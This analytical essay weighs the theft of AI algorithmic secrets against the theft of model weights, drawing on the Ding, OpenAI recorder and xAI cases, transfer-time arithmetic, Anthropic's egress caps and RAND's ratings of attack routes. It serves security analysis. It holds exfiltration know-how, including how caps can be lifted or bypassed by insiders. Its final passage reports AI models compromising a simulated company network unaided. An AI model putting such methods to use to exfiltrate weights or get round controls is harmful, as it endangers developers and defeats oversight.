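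Stolen weights fall behind newer models as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, on top of the roughly threefold gain from better algorithms. If both trends continue, a model stolen today would in a year have about a fifteenth of the effective computing power behind the newest models. It could still do everything it could on the day of the theft, which may be enough for a thief with an immediate use for it. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, but a thief can't learn anything about the weights from a stolen method.

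RAND's example of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Someone who stole the core of this method before its inventors described it publicly would not have gained a model to run, but they could have made any large language model they trained far more usable. That advantage would have carried over to each new generation of models.

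The example also shows that the value of a stolen secret depends on timing. The inventors published the technique in 2017, and the chatbots that made it so valuable came years later. A thief who had taken it in 2016 would have had to wait for a good language model to apply it to. Secrets also vary widely in how long they stay valuable. Some give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds them or they become obsolete.

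Using a stolen method also takes data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this partly to better algorithms, and don't suggest that DeepSeek stole them. But DeepSeek also had a lot of hardware. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and analysts estimated its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A thief without such resources could still sell a stolen method to someone who has them, or use it to fix a particular weakness.

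### Could a start-up have rebuilt Google's system?

Ding's trial included a dispute over how useful his documents would be to a competitor. The dispute was partly about how much of an engineering system anyone can write down.

Engineers call the rest tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have but never write down. Some algorithmic insights exist only in this form, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Design documents probably leave much of it out, because engineers write them for colleagues who already know the surrounding system and can ask when something is unclear. A specification also records the design that the company chose, but often omits the ones it tried and abandoned. Knowledge of what doesn't work was one of the themes that the RAND researchers tracked in the workshop discussions, and a company without it may have to repeat the failures.

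But Ding had worked on Google's data-centre software for more than four years, and would have brought that experience to Zhisuan along with the files. An insider who leaves to start a company can fill some of the gaps in the documents himself.

Ding's ability to fill the gaps would have depended on the document. The papers on managing and connecting chips were closest to both Zhisuan's planned software and Ding's experience. Zhisuan would have needed chip designers and access to an advanced chip factory to use the specifications for Google's TPU directly. Those specifications were also less transferable than a good training method, because they described a chip that only Google makes.

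A full rebuild therefore looks unlikely, though the software papers could well have saved Zhisuan some time. Nobody can check this against what happened, because prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding even opened the notes after uploading them.

Tacit knowledge would protect Google much less against an established AI company or chip designer, which already employs people who have solved similar problems and may need only one missing detail. Some algorithmic secrets also involve very little tacit knowledge, because a researcher can explain them in a few sentences and the listener can test them the same afternoon.

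### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

A recent criminal case at OpenAI involves a secret that someone could steal without copying a file. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. On 9 October, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company dismissed him the same day.

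Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid the audio recording device around 28 September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes camera footage of him near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings. People in the room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and OpenAI's unpublished technical progress. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that staff allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October.

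He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. His lawyer had already called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

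OpenAI said that nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data, which is reassuring about the company's servers. A microphone behind a television would not have picked up any of those things, but it might have recorded executives talking about a training method. The recordings were encrypted when OpenAI found the device, and by mid-October neither the company nor the prosecutors had said what was on them.

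American officials have presented the case as a matter of national security, but Constantin noted in mid-October that they had not alleged a motive or accused a foreign government of directing Alfozan. A few days later, prosecutors cited his Saudi connections to argue that he might flee if released. They alleged that he had been in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defence says the official is a relative by marriage. The judge kept Alfozan in custody.

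Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the royal was trying to recruit Alfozan for a job on a planned Saudi AI project. If that is true, at least one influential Saudi wanted the engineer himself, and hiring an engineer is a legal way to acquire much of his know-how.

Whoever planted the recorder, the case illustrates one of RAND's findings. A recording of the right meeting may be all someone needs to steal an algorithmic secret, and software that watches for file transfers, like the system that missed Ding's uploads, would have nothing to detect. Bugging a room is at most an early step in a long operation to steal weights, perhaps a way to learn who holds which credentials.

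### xAI's departing engineers

An employee can copy source code like any other document, but the code can also show exactly how a company trains its models. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought two lawsuits over the source code of its chatbot, Grok.

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, on 28 August. He had allegedly uploaded the company's entire code base to a personal cloud account before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, unlawfully accessing computer data and committing fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI said Li had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing. FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he later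 learned that he was under criminal investigation.

On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order against Li. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave him three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. It also barred him from communicating about generative AI with anyone at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion. Examiners could wipe his laptop, but the only way to keep Li from passing on what he remembered was to stop him from talking. The ban would end once xAI confirmed the deletion, although Li would still remember whatever he had learned.

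Later in September xAI sued OpenAI itself. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI that summer, and xAI accused OpenAI of inducing some of them to bring secrets. The suit focused on Li and on Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied code to his own device. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted the material before he joined, and that it had withdrawn Li's job offer before he started.

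In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler lists the secrets that xAI said were at stake, including Grok's source code and training processes, the design of its computing clusters, its methods for building data centres, and business plans. Her list does not include Grok's weights. One possible explanation is that an engineer joining a company with its own leading model has much more use for a competitor's methods than for its weights, though the weights may also have been harder to take.

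Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that Li and Fraiture had moved source code to their personal devices, but that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", Daily Journal reported. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so her ruling is not a finding that either man stole anything. xAI then filed a new complaint about a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it with prejudice on 15 June, which means that xAI cannot file the claim again. She considered it routine for employers to ask candidates about their past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The separate suit against Li was still pending then.

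The litigation also shows how hard it is to trace a stolen method. If a salesman takes a customer list, his old employer will notice when the customers start getting calls. A method used to train a competitor's model may leave no visible sign, as Tishler points out, and even the model's developers may be unable to say which piece of code produced which ability. A court got around a similar problem in an earlier case she mentions. Former leaders of the self-driving car company WeRide had allegedly copied its source code and founded a rival, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in so little time, and the court found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction. AI companies release new abilities so often that a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence against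 them.

### What follows for premise 2

Premise 2 is much more plausible for algorithmic secrets than for weights. Many algorithmic secrets are in internal documents and code, which employees open on laptops and can copy the way Ding did. If Google had kept papers on its training methods on the same website, with the same restrictions, an employee who could read them could probably have copied them too. This supports *d* ≥ *w* when *w* is the difficulty of taking an algorithmic secret. Ding's case gives almost no support when *w* is the difficulty of taking the weights, because he never had to get a large file off a protected server. The weights may still have been badly protected, but showing that would require evidence about the servers.

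Ding's case is also a limited guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets. The alleged trade secrets in his case concerned chips, networks and the software that runs them, and he had permission to read them. Google may well have kept its best training methods to a much smaller group. xAI said that it restricted Grok's code to a small number of engineers and executives. Its suit against Li suggests that such a restriction doesn't prevent theft by people who have access, but it would have kept out an engineer in Ding's position.

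Judging by document theft can also make algorithmic secrets look safer than they are, because people can explain methods aloud. A company that blocked every suspicious upload could still lose its secrets through a hidden microphone, a talkative researcher or a job interview. So a failure to protect documents is some evidence that written methods are exposed, but success in protecting them is little evidence that the methods are safe.

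Documents and algorithmic secrets can also differ in how long they stay useful. Ding uploaded files over eleven months, and descriptions of chips and data centres can stay useful for that long, but some training methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks. A thief who wants such a method has to know what to look for and get it out quickly. Ding's case shows only that an employee could copy many documents slowly.

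## Whether the size of a weight file protects it

Ding could take his documents a few at a time because each one was small and useful on its own. Someone stealing a model's weights has to move one very large file, and at least one AI company is trying to use that size as a defence. Whether this works depends on how fast the thief can transfer the file out and how soon someone notices.

### How large the file is

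Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters, and each one takes up a certain amount of storage. So:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, which makes the weight file of a trillion-parameter model 2 terabytes.

The trillion is an assumption, because the leading closed companies don't publish the sizes of their models. We can check it against open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). At two bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, but the published files total only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

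The files are smaller because Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit, or half-byte, weights. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. The rest is probably scaling factors, which compact number formats need, and parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision. The journalist 问舟 (2026) calculated in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model's successor would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 1.4 at half a byte.

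Two terabytes is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for the size of a large model in 2026, though a company that doesn't release its weights could well have one several times bigger.

Ding uploaded about 14,000 pages, or about 1.4 gigabytes assuming 100 kilobytes a page. U.S. prosecutors in an unrelated case used the same page size in the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), equating a gigabyte with about 10,000 pages of images and text. Page counts in the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) imply a much smaller size, about 15 kilobytes for a page in Microsoft Word, which would shrink Ding's collection to about 0.2 gigabytes. The larger page size is probably closer for Ding's files, since he copied screenshots as well as text. Even if he uploaded 1.4 gigabytes, a 2-terabyte weight file would be about 1,400 times as large.

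### How long it takes to move

Engineers measure network speed in bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte. If a file has *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits per second, the transfer takes

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds

The table applies this to Ding's documents, the Kimi K3 files and the assumed 2-terabyte file.

| Speed of connection | Ding's documents (1.4 GB) | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | Trillion-parameter model (2 TB) |
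|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 11 seconds | 3.5 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 2 minutes | 35 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 3.1 hours | 144 days | 185 days |

Size hardly protects the weights on a gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have. Someone could transfer them in an afternoon. People who want to run Kimi K3 on their own machines legitimately download files of this size.

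At one megabit a second, the weights take about 185 days to transfer and Ding's documents take about three hours. The slower connection makes both transfers take a thousand times longer, but a thief can easily wait three hours. To make the documents take 185 days as well, Google would have had to limit Ding's connection to about 700 bits a second, which would have been too slow for him to do his job.

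Algorithmic secrets are often smaller still. If the code for a training method has 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, it takes up 2 megabytes, which a connection of one megabit a second can send in 16 seconds. A thief doesn't need a connection to take a method that fits in a sentence. A limit on outgoing data can therefore do a great deal to protect weights, but almost nothing to protect code or methods that short.

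A weight thief also loses more than a document thief if the transfer is interrupted. If Google had stopped Ding halfway, he would still have had hundreds of readable documents, but half a weight file is unlikely to work as a useful model.

Even if a thief gets the whole file, a slow theft leaves the stolen model further behind the newest ones. If effective computing power keeps growing about fifteenfold a year, as the trends in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imply, a model that takes 185 days to steal would have about a quarter of the newest models' effective computing power by the time the theft was complete.

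### Outbound data caps

An outbound data cap limits how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early version, which the company calls "egress bandwidth controls" and introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where Anthropic keeps its weights. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Most of the company's other new measures, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, followed established practice elsewhere. Anthropic considered these controls more experimental.

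Limiting outgoing data doesn't depend on keeping intruders out. An attacker who has stolen passwords and taken over servers still has to move a large amount of data to steal the weights. Anthropic also found that the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

But the cap was not yet low enough to stop a theft of weights by itself. Anthropic called it preliminary and expected "over time" to reach rates that would make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't work out how long a transfer would have taken.

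A cap only buys time, and the company has to use that time to catch the thief. If staff need *D* days to notice the transfer and stop it, the cap protects the weights only when

*D* < 8*S* / (86,400 × *r*)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Ding's case provides two very different values of *D*. Google detected his upload of December 2023 within six days, but took 587 days to find the first of his earlier ones. With a cap of one megabit a second, a thief could move about 3 per cent of a 2-terabyte file in six days. In 587 days he could move the whole file three times.

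That comparison probably understates the defenders' chances of detecting a theft. Ding's main series of uploads averaged about 4 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a photograph, and Google had to pick them out from the ordinary activity of its entire workforce. Moving 2 terabytes over the same eleven months would take nearly 6 gigabytes a day. That should be much easier to spot when it comes from a server that has little need to send anything outside.

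How easily a cap on outgoing data can protect the weights depends on what else the server sends. A company that sells access to a model has to set the cap high enough to let answers reach its customers. If this legitimate traffic came to 100 gigabytes a day, it would equal the size of the weight file in 20 days. Security staff could then learn little from the total volume and would need to know what the traffic contained. A system used only for research could work under a much tighter cap.

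The file may also shrink for reasons unrelated to security. If a company switches from two bytes per parameter to half a byte to run its model more cheaply, the transfer time at one megabit a second falls from 185 days to 46. Its security staff would have to lower the cap to a quarter of the old rate to bring the transfer time back to 185 days.

A bandwidth cap on one system does not protect a copy of the weights on another. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include access approval and audit logs but not bandwidth limits, although the list is not meant to be complete.

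Whoever can change the cap or grant exceptions to it also has to be trustworthy. Anthropic's plans for further work in 2025 included reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

Anthropic's new standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and what the company called "basic insiders", employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded employees who had such access or could request it, and attackers from a state that had singled the company out. In a shorter statement that month, Anthropic said it would keep improving both the bandwidth controls and its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

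Anthropic added that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside and so in effect cap outbound network traffic at zero. A thief's most obvious option would then be to carry the data out of the building, as people at American intelligence agencies have done with very large amounts of data.

### Insiders who took terabytes

In March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing files about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. The upper figure is the size of 17 copies of a 2-terabyte weight file, while the lower is less than a tenth of one copy.

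The range is so wide because the CIA did not monitor what users did on the network that held the stolen files. This was a development network that the agency ran outside its main computer system. It had no effective controls on removable media such as portable drives, and several people shared administrator passwords. The task force admitted that it was making "educated assumptions" about how much was stolen. The public can't check those assumptions, because only redacted excerpts of the report are public. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explains that he obtained the excerpts from the Justice Department after the report had become evidence in a court case.

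The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the unit that built the tools. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes, including child pornography offences. *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives dates that help narrow the range. Schulte copied the unit's backups on 20 April 2016. By 5 May he had sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, using software that hides a sender's identity.

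That left him at most 15 days. Sending 180 gigabytes in that time takes a little over one megabit a second, which an ordinary home connection could manage. Sending 34 terabytes takes about 210 megabits a second continuously, and it is hard to believe he managed that from home through an anonymising network. He could have taken more from the office than he sent, but Vault 7 is weak evidence that anyone has moved tens of terabytes over the internet unnoticed.

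The task force's report also contains some evidence that size helped the defender. The network had a folder called Gold, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, because the CIA had protected the folder better and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones that were easier to use. The task force also wrote that Gold's size, "several terabytes, made it harder to export".

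In this case, the owner of a collection about as large as a weight file attributed its safety partly to its size. Size can't have made theft impossible, since shops were already selling portable drives of several terabytes in 2016. The collection's better protection may have mattered more than its size. WikiLeaks also said it was holding back most of what it had, so it may have had the collection without publishing it. Still, a thief in a hurry may well leave the largest files behind.

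Harold Martin took classified material over many years, from the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016, and kept it at his home and in his car, according to *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. He worked for at least seven private contractors, which placed him at government agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

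In a court filing of October 2016, the U.S. government estimated that the computers, external hard drives, discs and USB sticks seized from Martin held 50 terabytes of data. Investigators had not yet reviewed it all to find out where it came from or whether it was classified. Prosecutors expected much of it to be sensitive, but some may have been Martin's own files. He could therefore have stolen much less than the 50 terabytes people often say he took.

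Even if Martin stole all 50 terabytes, he took an average of only about 7 gigabytes a day over 20 years, roughly one and a half DVDs. An insider would need to take a similar amount, 6 gigabytes a day, to steal a 2-terabyte weight file in the time Ding spent on his uploads. Martin's case suggests that an insider who can keep going long enough can collect almost any amount of data. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) notes that officials never found proof that Martin shared the data with anyone.

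Both men worked inside the buildings where the secrets were kept. Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks over the internet, but first he had to get them home from the CIA. He could have used removable media, since the controls on it were missing. Martin's hoard was on drives and discs, along with six boxes of paper. If someone can attach a drive to the right machine and leave with it, the time needed depends on the speed of the drive. Copying 2 terabytes then takes hours, and a cap on network traffic does not slow it down.

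An AI company's researchers, by contrast, mostly work on laptops in offices, while the weights are on servers in data centres that few of them have reason to enter. The two cases are a better guide to what a data-centre technician could do, or a researcher at a company that lets people copy weights onto office machines. Ding copied files using a laptop, and the charges don't describe him removing any hardware.

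Schulte's case also shows that an administrator can undo a technical control. CIA managers removed his administrator rights after noticing that he had given himself unauthorized privileges. But he had secretly left an administrator session open, which he used to restore his privileges and reach the backups. He then deleted hundreds of log files. A person with that much control over an AI company's servers might also be able to lift a cap. The CIA did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks published the files almost a year later, so if a cap had delayed him by 185 days, the agency could not have used the extra time.

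### When size helps the defender

Size helps protect the weights when they can leave only through a slow, monitored connection and whoever monitors it can stop a transfer well before it ends. An attacker working from another country would face this obstacle at a company with a strict cap on outbound data. The cap raises *w*, the difficulty of getting the weights out, but barely changes *d*, the difficulty of getting documents out. Premise 2 requires *d* to be at least as great as *w*, so it would probably be false for this attacker.

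If a company has no cap, sets it too high, or keeps a copy of the weights somewhere less protected, a thief can copy the weights out in an afternoon, and their size adds very little to *w*. Anthropic's cap was still preliminary in May 2025, so it isn't safe to assume that a leading company had a strict one while Ding was copying his documents in 2022 and 2023.

Someone with physical access to the machines faces a different *w*. The theft could take only hours, whatever the speed of the network, and the obstacles are locked rooms, disabled ports and colleagues who might notice. This illustrates the problem with using one measure of difficulty for every attacker. The weights may be far harder to take than Ding's documents for a skilled hacker abroad, but easier for a technician with a key to the server room if he has no permission to read the documents.

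## From an employee acting alone to a state intelligence service

Premise 3 was that a state service can do at least what the employee did. The reasoning is that one careless engineer got Google's documents out by pasting them into Notes, so an organisation with trained officers, hackers and a large budget could surely do it too. Most people who cite the Ding case seem to find this step too obvious to defend.

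Ding's theft doesn't establish that a foreign intelligence service could do the same, even if the service is far more skilled at stealing. Ding already had a badge, a company laptop, permission to read the documents and an ordinary reason to open them. A foreign service has to acquire all of that, or find a way around it, before it can begin where he began.

RAND's scale puts insiders in OC3 and state services above them, but this doesn't settle the matter, because RAND built the ranking into its definitions and didn't derive it from real operations. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against each costs a similar amount, and notes that the defences overlap only in part. A company could therefore spend heavily on keeping gangs out and still have little protection against its own staff. Ding's success is evidence about Google's protection against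 insiders, but much weaker evidence about how Google would have fared against a gang, or against a state service that attacked from abroad like a very well-funded gang.

An intelligence service can also get inside a company by paying an employee, threatening one, or getting one of its own people hired. It then has an insider's access as well as its own hackers, money and patience. Google came to hear about Ding because he pitched to investors on a stage in Beijing, and someone like him with a service behind him would have had no need to seek investors.

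This reply is right as far as it goes, but recruiting an insider is an extra step, and it can fail. Let *a* be the chance that the service obtains access as good as the employee's. Let *q*ₑ be the chance that an employee with that access gets the material out alone, and *q*ₛ the chance that he does so with the service's help. Leaving aside attacks that need no insider, the service's overall chance is *a* × *q*ₛ. It does better than the lone employee only if

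*a* > *q*ₑ / *q*ₛ

Suppose copying documents is so easy that an employee acting alone succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a service's help raises this to 95 per cent. The service would then need about a 95 per cent chance of getting an insider to be as likely to succeed as the employee acting alone. Now suppose an employee has a 2 per cent chance of getting the weights out alone and a 20 per cent chance with help. The service would then be more likely to succeed than the employee acting alone if its chance of getting an insider were above 10 per cent.

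These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. An intelligence service's skills add least where the theft is easiest. Premise 3 is therefore least plausible for the kind of theft Ding committed, and more plausible for well-guarded weights, which an employee would need help to steal.

A service can also improve its odds by approaching several employees. But these approaches are hardly independent, because one employee who reports a strange offer can alert everyone else at the company.

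### Four grades of state involvement

Many cases that people call state espionage involve no intelligence service at all. Four grades of involvement help to sort them.

| Grade | What happens | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed by a service | An intelligence officer chooses the target and runs the operation | The officer's identity, instructions and reports |
| Paid or recruited by a service | An employee hands material to a service, or to an official doing a service's work, for money or favours | Payments, contacts, and a match between what the official wanted and what the employee took |
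| Encouraged by state policy | Nobody in government asks for the theft, but the thief responds to a programme that rewards it | Signs that the programme influenced the thief before or during the theft |
| Merely useful to a state | The thief acts for himself, and a state could benefit | Only that the state has a use for the material |

Xu Yanjun belongs in the first grade. He was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he used aliases and approached aviation experts by inviting them to give talks at Chinese universities. An engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio accepted one of these invitations in 2017 and met Xu on the trip.

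GE and the FBI then worked with the engineer, who kept up the correspondence. In early 2018 Xu asked for design information, and with the company's cooperation the engineer sent him a two-page document. Xu next asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and proposed a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu that April. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years.

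The defendant was a government intelligence officer, so the prosecutors did not have to infer a government's interest from a business plan. They had his messages to the engineer, and his phones and online backups contained records of his work for the ministry.

Xu's operation is also a direct test of the argument that a state service can steal whatever a lone employee can, and in this case the service failed. Xu had an intelligence service's money and cover, but after about a year he had almost nothing that GE had not chosen to give him. The engineer could have copied far more in an afternoon. The case shows that an intelligence service's resources don't guarantee it an insider, but we can't infer from one failure how often such approaches work, especially since the successful ones seldom reach court.

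Ahmad Abouammo's case is of the second grade, and his recruitment succeeded. He managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa at Twitter from 2013 to 2015. According to the Star-Telegram, prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in return for a $42,000 watch and two transfers of $100,000. A notice on a website for federal defence lawyers, *SCOTUS* (2026), puts the transfers at $300,000. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, among other crimes.

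The link rested on money from an official and on the kind of information the official received. It is much harder to think of a business reason for giving a government private details about its critics than for copying chip designs, which an employee may do in order to start a company.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Abouammo's favour on where the government may try a person for falsifying a document to obstruct an investigation (Coleman, *Federal criminal venue after Abouammo*, 2026). He had falsified an invoice at his home in Seattle, and the justices held unanimously that prosecutors were wrong to charge him in California, where the investigators were (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The Court reversed the lower court's judgment and sent the case back for further proceedings (*Abouammo v. United States*, 2026). The justices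 did not consider whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia, so the ruling gives no reason to move him to a lower grade. Abouammo had already left prison in June 2025, while his appeal was pending.

The watch and the transfers Abouammo received were worth between $242,000 and $342,000, so the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation would pay for about 30 or 40 people like him. But he handed over information about two people, which took up hardly any space. His case is a good precedent for bribing someone to copy documents. To steal weights, a service would have to recruit one of the far fewer people who can reach them, and that person would then have to move terabytes.

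Ding belongs in the fourth grade on the trial evidence, because the judge acquitted him of economic espionage and found nothing tying his associates to the Chinese state. Lyons sees the case as the product of a system that rewards theft, so he would presumably put Ding in the third. The best evidence for Lyons's view is Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme. But Ding applied about seven months after the last of his main uploads, so the application is weak evidence of his motive for them. He may still have known about such programmes earlier, because he had been looking for work in China since 2020.

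This matters for premise 3 because only cases in the first two grades show an intelligence service at work. Ding's case helps us estimate *e*, what an employee can overcome, and *d*, the difficulty of taking documents, but it provides no information about *s*, what a service can overcome. The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room may eventually provide more evidence, but nobody can grade that case until we know who wanted the recordings.

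### RAND's ratings of the routes to the weights

The court cases contain so little evidence about intelligence services and model weights that the best substitute is expert opinion. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and two who specialised in insider threats. It used their input to rate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 techniques. The ratings run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), with each point covering 20 percentage points. The table shows a selection.

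| Route | OC3: gangs and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people into giving access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a ready supply of such flaws | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
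| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If a score of 4 or 5 counts as "probably feasible", the experts judged 13 of the 38 routes probably feasible for a gang or an insider (OC3), 18 for a standard state operation (OC4) and 29 for a state's top-priority operation (OC5). The larger increase is between standard and top-priority state operations. For 14 of the routes, including bribery and extortion, a standard state operation scored no higher than a gang or an insider.

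A high score does not mean that an attack would be enough to steal a model, because RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks had to follow. An operation that needs three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, works about one time in three. The experts also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security, plus any specific defence the technique was meant to defeat. A leading AI company should be a harder target.

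For each route in the OC3 column, RAND also scored whichever member of the class was best at it, which might be a gang for software flaws and an employee for another route. No real attacker has all the scores in that column, and an engineer like Ding would have scored far lower on any route that needs hacking skill.

States have their greatest advantage in gaining access through people. The average score for the five human routes (bribery, extortion, planted employees, and two ways of using pressure or official permission to get access) rises from 2.4 for OC3 to 5.0 for OC5, while the average for the 15 routes that involve ordinary hacking rises only from 3.0 to 4.2. Averages of such rough scores are weak evidence, but they support the reply to the objection. These experts think a state that makes the theft a top priority is very likely to get its insider, while a gang will struggle to plant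 one.

Unfortunately, the experts disagreed most about the ratings that premise 3 depends on, which makes those ratings the least certain. Their opinions were fairly close on hacking and on the weaker attackers, but varied a great deal on human intelligence, physical access and supply chains, and on what OC4 and OC5 could do.

### A forecast that combines the two

In April 2025, Dean used RAND's five classes in a forecast about the theft of weights. He adjusted their details depending on whether the attacker wanted weights or algorithmic insights, which implies that one scale doesn't quite fit both.

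Dean's two-month limit for stealing weights turns a vague question about security into a question about upload speed. To move a 2-terabyte file in two months, a thief needs to upload at about three megabits a second, which an ordinary home connection can do. Larger files require faster uploads, and Dean assumed that frontier models would keep growing through early 2027 at roughly their past rate. If developers instead get the same performance from smaller models, for example by using more reinforcement learning, or if thieves compress the weights further, a limit on uploads would delay a theft less than it would under Dean's assumptions.

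In the scenario that the forecast accompanies, the Chinese thieves use the administrator credentials of an insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. The forecasters therefore answer the objection in the same way as the reply above, that the service acquires the access and supplies the skill. This is only a forecast, and the imagined theft is set in early 2027, which has not arrived. Dean's estimate of the companies' defences is also not independent of the experts' scores, because he took his classes of attacker from RAND.

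### AI models that break into networks

RAND rated the attackers of 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The result suggests how fast the feasibility of such attacks is changing.

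The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it is a fair stand-in for a small AI developer. The institute built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find in earlier test networks, but it did not do so in this one.

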